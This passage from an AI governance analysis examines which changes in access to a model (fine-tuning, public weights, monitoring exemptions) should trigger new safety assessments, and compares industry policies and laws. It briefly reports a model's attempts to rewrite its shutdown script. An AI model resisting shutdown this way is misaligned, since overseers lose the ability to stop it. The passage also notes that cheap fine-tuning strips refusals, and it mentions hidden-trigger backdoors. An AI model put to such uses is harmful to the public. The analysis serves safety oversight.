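| Monitoring exemption | No | Yes | Review of access | Yes, for exempt customers |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Not for the permission; yes for each variant | Yes, for each variant | Review of access, then of each variant | Yes, mainly for refusals |
| Public weights | No | Yes, if the release counts as the same system | Review of access; later variants are out of reach | Yes, for most of the argument |

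The rule about parameters gives the worst results because it would require a new assessment for a nightly patch that slightly improved the model's refusals, but not for publishing the weights.

Growth in users can raise expected harm even if every safeguard keeps working as tested, because expected harm in the uplift model is proportional to the number of attempts. If ten times as many users made ten times as many attempts, uplift in the invented example would rise from 0.02 to 0.2 successful attacks a year. Neither the rule about parameters nor the rule about safeguards would detect this. A review for every increase in users would be excessive, because a popular service gains users every day and most of them have no interest in causing harm. The developer should monitor its estimate of attempts instead.

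Offering a service in a new country may make its safeguards less effective, even if the model and the safeguards themselves stay the same. Classifiers may miss harmful requests if they have seen little text in the local language. Staff may also be worse at spotting forged identity documents from that country, and reporting the worst users to the authorities may achieve less there. But if the service already works in the language and the identity checks are equally good, the old evidence probably still applies. A rule that requires the same review for every new country does not distinguish between these situations.

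If some customers are exempt from monitoring, the red team's results no longer apply to them. Those results include time added for bans, and some of those bans would not happen without stored records. The developer has to repeat the test under the terms of the exemption, but only for the exempt customers. A rule triggered by any change in safeguards could easily lead the developer to reopen the whole case.

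For hosted fine-tuning, checking which claims in the safety argument a variant affects can take much less work than treating every variant as a new system, which requires assessing each one. If the argument already assumes that the model never refuses, a variant with weaker refusals doesn't affect any claim. The developer still has to test its classifiers and the skills that fine-tuning can add, but it can do much of this once, before customers get access, using variants it has deliberately made dangerous.

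### What neither label says about irreversibility

The labels "deployment change" and "system change" each cover some changes that a developer can reverse and some that it can't. Buhl and colleagues list both opening a service in a new country and publishing the weights as deployment changes, but a developer can block a country the next day and can never recall the weights. Among system changes, a developer can roll back a faulty classifier patch within minutes, but it can't roll back a tuned variant that a customer has downloaded.

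*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) describes deployment controls for open-weight models as static, because developers can't effectively update the safeguards. It also points out that restricted models can leak or be reproduced by others, so keeping a model on a server doesn't guarantee that every decision about it is reversible. Some changes are only partly reversible. For example, a developer can end a monitoring exemption at any time but can't recover records it never kept.

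Reversibility affects how sure a developer needs to be. Suppose it is 90% confident that a new level of access is safe, and that uplift will be 0.5 successful attacks a year if it is wrong. On a hosted service, it notices the mistake after three months and withdraws the access. With public weights, attackers go on using the model for three years, until better ones replace it. Ignoring the gradual rise and fall in risk, the expected harm from the mistake is:

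```
hosted:          0.10 × 0.5 × 0.25 years = 0.0125
public weights:  0.10 × 0.5 × 3 years    = 0.15
```

If an error is equally likely in both cases, its expected harm is twelve times as high when the developer can't undo it. To bring that down to the expected harm of an error it can undo, the developer would have to be more than 99% confident before the release that it hadn't made the error.

The mistake also becomes harder to notice. Buhl and colleagues want developers to keep comparing the safety case with what happens in use, for example by checking whether a refusal-training method succeeds as often as the case predicted. After a public release, the developer doesn't see users' requests or the model's answers.

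Looking for unsupported claims reveals part of this problem in the misuse safety case, because in C2.1 the developer promises to correct problems within a month. An inability argument might include no such promise. All its claims could appear to hold after a release, yet the developer would be unable to act if its tests were wrong. The developer therefore needs to ask separately whether the change can be reversed, whatever rule it uses for the rest.

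### Railways

Railway companies in the European Union already face this question. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) avoids a dispute over labels by covering technical and operational changes, as well as organisational changes that could affect operation or maintenance. It defines a system as "any part of the railway system which is subjected to a change".

If a change affects safety and the country has no rule of its own, the company proposing it uses expert judgement to decide whether it is significant. The regulation gives six criteria:

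- **Failure consequence** is the "credible worst-case scenario in the event of failure of the system under assessment", allowing for safety barriers outside that system.
- **Novelty** covers both what is innovative in the railway sector and "what is new for the organisation implementing the change".
- **Complexity** means simply the "complexity of the change".
- **Monitoring** asks whether the company would be unable to keep watch on the change for as long as the system exists "and intervene appropriately".
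- **Reversibility** concerns "the inability to revert to the system before the change".
- **Additionality** requires the company to consider the change together with recent safety-related changes that it "judged" too minor to be significant.

For a significant change, the company must do a full risk assessment, and an independent body examines both the process and the results. For any other change that affects safety, the company only has to keep documents that justify its decision.

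Releasing weights publicly rates poorly on both monitoring and reversibility, and the worst case is also severe if the model has dangerous capabilities. A monitoring exemption is clearly a relevant change under the monitoring criterion, even though the model is the same. Hosted fine-tuning may be new and complex for a developer that has never offered it, but the developer can monitor the service and shut it down. Offering the model in a new country will often be a minor change by these criteria. A modest increase in users will often be minor too, until the developer considers additionality. Ten successive increases of 20% multiply the number of users by about six, and a developer that judged each increase separately might never notice a significant change.

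The criteria have no weights or cut-off, so two developers could assess the same fine-tuning service and disagree about whether it is significant. The proposer also has an interest in the answer. Even the independent assessor can come from inside the company if they meet the requirements for competence and independence.

Another railway rule would improve arguments about marginal risk. A company may judge a system by comparing it with a reference system, but the European Commission requires the reference to be "proven in use to have an acceptable safety level". A developer that compares its model with whatever is already public faces no such requirement. Under the railway rule, it couldn't use GLM-5.3 as a reference until someone had shown that the risk from GLM-5.3 was acceptable.

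### Nuclear plants

The American rule for nuclear plants, eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, is more specific. It starts from the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the equipment, the procedures and the analysis showing that they work. It defines a change as anything added, removed or modified that affects a design function, how staff perform or control that function, or "an evaluation that demonstrates that intended functions will be accomplished". The procedures include assumptions about what operators will do and how fast they will respond. In an AI safety case, the promise to correct problems within a month would be an assumption of this kind.

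The operator needs a licence amendment if the change requires new technical specifications in the licence or meets any of eight tests. The table gives the main wording of each test and a possible counterpart for an AI assistant. The counterparts are only analogies, since the rule has no legal force outside nuclear plants.

| Nuclear test | Possible counterpart | Changes likely to meet it |
|---|---|---|
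| "more than a minimal increase in the frequency of occurrence of an accident" | More successful attacks by the known pathway | Public weights; more users if attempts rise |
| "more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of occurrence of a malfunction" | Safeguards fail more often | Hosted fine-tuning; public weights; a new country if classifiers handle its language badly |
| "more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident" | Each successful attack does more damage | Fine-tuning of either kind, if it adds skills |
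| "more than a minimal increase in the consequences of a malfunction" | A failed safeguard gives an attacker more help before anyone responds | Monitoring exemption; public weights |
| "an accident of a different type than any previously evaluated" | A second pathway to harm | Fine-tuning of either kind, if it adds skills |
| A malfunction "with a different result than any previously evaluated" | A variant that refuses plain requests but obeys a hidden trigger | Hosted fine-tuning; public weights |
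| A limit for a barrier against radioactive release "being exceeded or altered" | Evasion cost below the level the case relies on | Monitoring exemption; hosted fine-tuning; public weights |
| "a departure from a method of evaluation" | An automated audit in place of the original red team | Hosted fine-tuning, if the developer tests variants this way |

If the answer to any one of the questions is yes, the operator must obtain an amendment before it makes the change. This order is essential for public weights, because a regulator that objected a month after the release could do nothing about the copies. If an operator decides it needs no amendment, it must record its reasons and send the regulator a summary at least every 24 months. That interval may be reasonable for a replaced pump, but it would be far too long for a model that thousands of people can download on the first day.

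None of the eight tests covers whether the operator can reverse the change. That omission matters less for a reactor than for a model, because nobody can copy a reactor and pass it on. The rule also protects less well against gradual drift than the railway rule does. Its baseline safety analysis report includes earlier changes, so a series of individually minimal increases could add up, as a series of model releases can. A test for additionality would help to prevent this.

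In July, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which enforces the rule, proposed loosening it to let operators use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is no more than minimal (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). Operators with an approved programme for checking their methods could also change some of those methods without the review they now need. The proposal was apparently not final by late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the same presidential order.

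AI developers are poorly placed to copy the numerical approach. The uplift model's parameters are highly uncertain, and a developer could choose values that make almost any increase look minimal. An outsider can more easily check the answers to questions such as whether a change creates a new pathway to harm, or whether the red team tested the same safeguards.

### Writing the answer into the scope

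A developer could use the claims to decide what needs new evidence, and the railway criteria to decide how much confidence and outside review to require. Fixed triggers would make this easier to enforce. Clymer and colleagues recommend turning guidelines for safety cases into hard standards where possible, but Feakins and colleagues object that such standards are rigid and that safety cases are meant to adapt to their context. A reasonable compromise would be to write triggers into the scope of each safety case, since the developer would have to state them in advance but could fit them to its own argument.

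For the developer in the misuse safety case, with a risk threshold of 0.03 successful attacks a year, the scope might say:

- **More users:** The case holds for up to 15 expected attempts a year, the number at which uplift reaches 0.03. The developer measures growth from the original estimate, even after later updates.
- **A new country:** The case holds wherever the red team has tested the main languages and the identity checks. Elsewhere, the developer tests them before opening the service.
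- **Monitoring exemption:** The developer repeats the red-team exercise without the missing records, and grants the exemption only if estimated risk across all customers stays below the threshold.
- **Hosted fine-tuning:** The red team attacks a variant that never refuses, and other staff train variants to be as dangerous as possible. The developer repeats both tests when it offers customers new training methods.
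- **Public weights:** The case doesn't apply. The developer writes a new one that relies on no server-side safeguard or later correction, and an outside reviewer finishes assessing it before anyone can download the model.

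## What do developers' policies and the law require before access is widened?

Developers rarely publish full safety cases, but most large ones publish a policy on when they test a model and who approves its release. DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 has unusually detailed rules for releasing weights, since the company routinely lets people download its models.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

The policy covers two channels, downloadable weights and service through DeepSeek's website and API. DeepSeek evaluates the two separately, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). ChinaTechNews also describes separate approvals, which TechNode does not, so it is more certain that a weak model needs two assessments than that it needs two approvals.

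程 reports that in each assessment, DeepSeek considers what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the mitigations available in the channel being assessed reduce the risk to an acceptable level. For a weight release, DeepSeek cannot count its server-side guardrails among those mitigations.

DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation, and loss of control. A model with ordinary overall scores can therefore still reach the top tier for cyberattacks.

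| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary assessment, including tests without guardrails |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models | A red-line analysis, strict mitigations, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
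| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier models | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the committee |

The frontier models in this comparison are the leading models that their developers offer only through controlled access. DeepSeek's red lines are levels of risk that it will not accept. It takes them from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory that sets five red lines across the four areas. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) explains that each depends on the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible. A model could therefore stay below a red line on DeepSeek's servers but cross it once people can download the model.

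If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to Ifeng's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Removing the capability would bring DeepSeek's safety case closer to an inability argument. Its Chinese competitors Alibaba and Tencent seem to be taking a similar approach, since Guancha reports that they recently announced steps to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

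At L2, DeepSeek prioritizes mitigations that still work after release. This condition is sensible but will be hard to meet, because fine-tuning has defeated most of the safeguards that researchers have tried to build into weights.

DeepSeek also records five things about each risk: its severity, its likelihood, the uncertainty and where it comes from, the release's marginal contribution, and its cumulative contribution. Recording the cumulative contribution should help DeepSeek notice when many small increases add up. But the tiers depend only on comparisons with other models. Once another developer publishes a more dangerous model, a DeepSeek model that was L2 or L3 becomes L1, although it is as dangerous as before.

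### What DeepSeek leaves undefined

DeepSeek does not specify how large the L3 margin must be, and 程 asks how anyone would quantify it. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement, sets no fixed numerical limits, and does not commit to publishing its full analyses. An outsider could learn that DeepSeek had judged the margin sufficient but be unable to check whether another expert would agree.

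The committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee may invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews adds that the staff who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release, which should protect the test results from commercial pressure. The rule gives less protection to the final decision, because the committee includes people whose teams want the model released.

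The tiers could also miss some risks at L1. DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind the best open models in every area that Concordia AI tested, so it would probably count as L1 in all of them. It would then not need a red-line analysis, despite its attempts to rewrite its shutdown script. DeepSeek recognises that inclination matters as well as ability, and 刘 notes that it distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that can but tends not to. The ordinary assessment should pick up a bad tendency, but the tier, which decides how much further scrutiny the model gets, depends on capability.

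Published accounts of the policy don't mention DeepSeek testing the model by fine-tuning it to remove its refusals. OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss. Without one, DeepSeek could underestimate what a hostile customer can do by fine-tuning the weights. The accounts also don't list hosted fine-tuning as a separate channel.

According to 程, the policy relies partly on licence and acceptable-use terms that cover the four kinds of harm. But DeepSeek releases most of its models under the permissive MIT licence, so any such restrictions would have to come from a separate agreement.

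It is also unclear whether the policy is in force. On 4 December, the day after publication, Guancha noticed the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and worked from copies readers had saved. Guancha gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have been correcting an error or changed its mind, and because the policy is voluntary, it could do either without outside approval.

### OpenAI's trigger for fine-tuning and weights

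Among the American developers' policies, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* deals with wider access most directly. The April 2025 version treats a significant change in how customers can use an existing model as a deployment that needs evaluation if existing reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply after the change. OpenAI gives enabling fine-tuning and releasing weights as examples of such changes.

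This is close to asking which claims in a safety case are no longer supported. OpenAI has to decide whether its old evidence still applies, not whether fine-tuning changes the system or its deployment. For a model that depends on refusals, the old evidence usually won't apply. But OpenAI makes that decision itself, so it could avoid a new assessment by interpreting "reasonably" generously.

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, when the framework applies, an internal safety group reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, judges the remaining risk, and advises the company's leaders on whether to deploy. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that a model with High biological or chemical capability needs safeguards against misuse before external deployment. Classifiers and bans can meet this requirement for an API, but OpenAI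 would need a very durable safeguard to publish the weights of a High model.

The 2025 version also weakened one commitment. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models and accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was still happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework. Under the current wording, testers should match their methods to the access that people will get, for example by fine-tuning a model before its weights are released. They should also test a version that rarely refuses. OpenAI can therefore test a hosted model without refusals and still not learn what capabilities customers could add by fine-tuning it. Matching the test to customers' access should mean fine-tuning any model that they will be able to fine-tune, but this is not explicit in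 the framework.

OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risk has changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions leave OpenAI less freedom than a developer that treats the worst public model as its baseline, but a competitor's release could still lower OpenAI's standard.

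eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. If the new version dropped the examples of fine-tuning and weight release, it would remove the clearest trigger of this kind in any large developer's policy.

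### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's early policies set capability levels and required safeguards for each. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the policy has centred on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the overall danger from its models.

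The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July has sections on the timing, content and external review of these reports, but none on changes in access. Anthropic publishes the reports every few months and links extra updates mainly to more capable models. Offering fine-tuning access to an existing model would therefore not clearly require a new report. The next regular report could cover the change, but customers might have been training variants for months by then.

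External review might catch a mistake. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside review of Risk Reports. The trust must also approve the reviewers. This is a stronger check than an internal committee, but it applies to the reports and only indirectly to each decision about access.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy was more explicit about access through partners' platforms. For models that needed its stronger safeguards, it required Anthropic to document how those safeguards would hold on a platform with different protections. That is the right requirement for a model that customers reach through a cloud company.

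The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires an internal body to approve a safety case before general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level. After the first external deployment, new capabilities or a material improvement in performance lead to further assessment. Fine-tuning might well produce either, but customers can fine-tune a model only after Google has granted access. Releasing a model's weights would not itself improve performance. The framework's trigger therefore suits new models better than wider access to existing ones, although Google could still review a decision to offer fine-tuning or release weights, and its researchers recognise a fine-tuning API as a separate route to misuse.

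Meta's February 2025 framework bases release decisions on the level of risk. If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios that Meta considers, the company keeps it internal until mitigations reduce the risk. The thresholds are the same for hosted access and published weights. Shared thresholds could work well if Meta assessed every model as though its weights were public, but a model that passed only because of server-side safeguards would need another assessment before Meta published its weights.

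| Developer | If it opens hosted fine-tuning | If it releases the weights of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No specific rule in published accounts | A separate assessment without guardrails; committee approval from L2 |
| OpenAI | A new assessment if the old reports no longer fit | The same, with fine-tuning as part of the tests |
| Anthropic | No specific trigger; the next Risk Report could cover it | No specific trigger |
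| Google DeepMind | A new assessment if capabilities rise materially | No specific trigger if capabilities stay the same |
| Meta | Depends on the assessed level of risk | Depends on the assessed level of risk |

The table compares policies of different ages, and companies may do more or less than they promise. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the think tank CFG, point out that Meta released its most advanced models with open weights and published no assessment of them against its own framework. Meta had not promised to publish one. Mistral, which also releases weights, had only a framework for moderating inputs and no further capability testing.

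### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change to an AI system, after it reaches the market, that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the rules or alters its intended purpose. Because the term concerns AI systems and mainly matters for high-risk ones, such as software that helps to select job applicants, it addresses the problem of wider access less directly than its name suggests.

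Suppose a company buys a recruitment system and retrains its model so that the system no longer meets the accuracy requirements. If the original assessment didn't foresee this, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties, including a new conformity assessment. The developer of the underlying language model doesn't take on these duties merely by offering a fine-tuning service.

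The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude. The rules are strictest for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A provider that publishes a model's weights under a free licence is exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk.

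Under EU law, a provider places a model on the market only once, when it first makes the model available in the EU. Publishing the weights of a model already offered there through an API therefore doesn't count as placing a new model on the market. But the provider's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk continues after launch, so it must account for a weight release that makes its old assessment obsolete.

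The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, makes that duty more concrete. For each model, signatories write a report explaining why its systemic risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. Examples include further training that changes the model's capabilities, a material change in how people use the model, and serious incidents.

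A developer whose justification relies on refusals and classifiers would soon have to update its report if it published the weights. Offering hosted fine-tuning would also require an update if the justification assumed that customers can't alter the refusals. If the developer had already tested a model without refusals and trained it for harm, it might have nothing to update.

The deadline is less clear. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the signatory must finish the new assessment before making the changed model available. For other triggers, it has a reasonable time after it learns of the problem. Publishing unchanged weights is deliberate but arguably does not change the model, so the deadline may depend on whether wider access counts as a system change or a deployment change. On a literal reading, a developer could publish the weights first and update the report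 afterwards, when nobody could recall the copies. A reading closer to the Code's purpose would require the assessment first.

Other parts of the Code support that reading. Safeguards must resist attacks such as fine-tuning well enough for the way the developer distributes the model. Developers also set points between full assessments at which they will run lighter evaluations, and they may define those points by who has access. The Code mentions keeping weights private at first as one way to stage a release. Özcan and colleagues see the emphasis on assessment before release as a response to how hard open models are to monitor afterwards.

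### When a customer becomes a provider

Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model may become a provider too. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission reserves this for modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model:

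```
modifier becomes a provider if   C_modification > C_original / 3
```

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk.

Very few customers would reach this threshold. To reach it with a one-trillion-parameter model that took 10^26 calculations to train, a customer would have to fine-tune on about 5.6 trillion tokens, by the usual estimate. Ten passes over 100 harmful examples would use roughly one eleven-millionth of that compute and could still remove most of the model's refusals. A customer could therefore greatly increase the risk from the model without becoming a provider.

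The Commission has a good reason for setting a high threshold. A dentist who fine-tunes a model to write appointment letters shouldn't have to produce a systemic risk assessment, and a computing test is much easier to apply than a judgement about danger. But the amount of computing used measures the size of a modification better than its effect on safety, since attacks on refusals can take very little. Because the threshold is high, most customers will never have to assess what they make, so the original developer remains the main party with duties and has to consider what customers might make before giving them access.

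Signing the Code is voluntary. Özcan and colleagues report that Mistral has committed to it, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the company's safety framework under the Code. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign still has the duties in the Act but must show by other means that it meets them.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, defines "deploy" to include making a frontier model available to someone else for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company that offers hosted fine-tuning makes the model available for modification, and one that publishes weights makes it available for copying as well.

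The duty to publish a transparency report is narrower. A developer must publish one before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Publishing the unchanged weights of a model already offered through an API is a new way of deploying it, but the model is neither new nor modified, so on a plain reading the release doesn't require a new report.

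Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how they review risk assessments and mitigations when deciding to deploy a model, which arguably includes deciding to publish its weights. It must also explain how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, so developers largely set that threshold themselves.

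This gives the wording of voluntary policies legal importance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to meet California's requirement, overlaps with its *Preparedness Framework*. If the framework a company publishes under the law promises a new assessment before fine-tuning is enabled, breaking that promise can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. A company with a vaguer framework has fewer commitments it could be penalized for breaking. Companies can also change their frameworks, provided they publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. They could not simply take the document down, as DeepSeek apparently did.

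Hosted fine-tuning raises the harder problem of whether a customer's variant is a substantially modified version that the provider deploys. It could be read that way, because the provider runs the variant and makes it available to the customer. Applied strictly, that reading could require a public report for each of thousands of private variants. A developer would more plausibly set a threshold in its framework and publish one report on the service. The customer is unlikely to have duties of its own, because a frontier developer is someone who has personally used more than 10^26 calculations to train the model.

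That threshold leaves out many open models. Inkling 2 Small has about 17 billion active parameters, so Thinking Machines would have to train it on around 980 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 calculations. Even reaching the EU's lower threshold, at which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, would take around 98 trillion. These figures leave out computing for experiments and generating training data, but they suggest that Thinking Machines could release the model without triggering California's duties. The Commission can still classify a model below the EU threshold as posing systemic risk for other reasons.

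California's law also limits the baseline a developer can use. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form, but only if the source isn't a foundation model. Under this exclusion, a developer can discount a danger because a textbook or website gives the same information, but not because another company's open model does. The law is stricter on this point than the usual marginal-risk argument.

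New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version dropped that ban and closely follows California's approach, so the same gap probably remains for unchanged weights. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But developers can report only the incidents they find out about, which may be very few once people run the model on their own machines.

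| Law | New duty when a developer opens fine-tuning | New duty when it publishes weights already available through an API | Duty on a customer who fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Update the model report if the old justification no longer holds | The same; whether before release is debatable | Usually none, unless they use over a third of the original computing or substantially modify a high-risk system |
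| California SB 53 | Follow its own framework; a new transparency report if variants count as substantially modified | Follow its own framework; probably no new transparency report | None for almost all customers |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably much the same as in California | Probably much the same as in California | Probably none for almost all customers |

The framework duties in both states apply only to large developers, and the EU row covers only providers that have signed the Code and whose models have systemic risk. None of these laws requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before publishing weights, whereas a nuclear operator must get permission before making a significant change to a plant.

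### A common system of tiers

Özcan and colleagues argue that voluntary policies produce arbitrary results. They write that a model one company considers too dangerous to open "can be freely published by another with minimal evaluation". Their example is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had flagged in 2025 as potentially able to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1 did better on general benchmarks, and anyone could download it. This example gives their argument limited support, because a better general score doesn't show that R1 was better at helping with weapons. They concede that the benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed measures of risk.

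One proposal is for developers, governments and testing institutes to agree on tiers of access, with more open access for models that have better evidence of safety. Most models could stay fully open. If a model passes a danger threshold but would be valuable to science, developers could let verified researchers download the weights. Medical databases such as the UK Biobank already give data to approved users who must keep it secure. Other researchers could experiment on the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights. The most capable models might not qualify for any open tier.

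Safety cases would help decide which tier a model belongs in. Özcan and colleagues recommend the AI Security Institute's approach. They also want the national testing institutes to develop common thresholds, because a model published in one country is available in the others. They would like formal international standards eventually but expect these to take too long.

The proposal would make decisions more consistent and, unlike DeepSeek's approach, would not rely on a single company's judgement. However, it gives no numbers for the thresholds, and the medical comparison is imperfect because a leak from a research database harms the people whose records are in it, while one leaked copy of a dangerous model can help attackers anywhere. Each additional approved holder also raises the chance of a leak. A tier for verified researchers would therefore need few holders and strict security, or a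 model whose public release would be tolerable anyway.

Özcan and colleagues also hope that better safeguards will let developers open more capable models over time, and they name TAR as a promising approach. But researchers had already broken TAR in 2024, so for now developers would have to assume, when assigning tiers, that anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.
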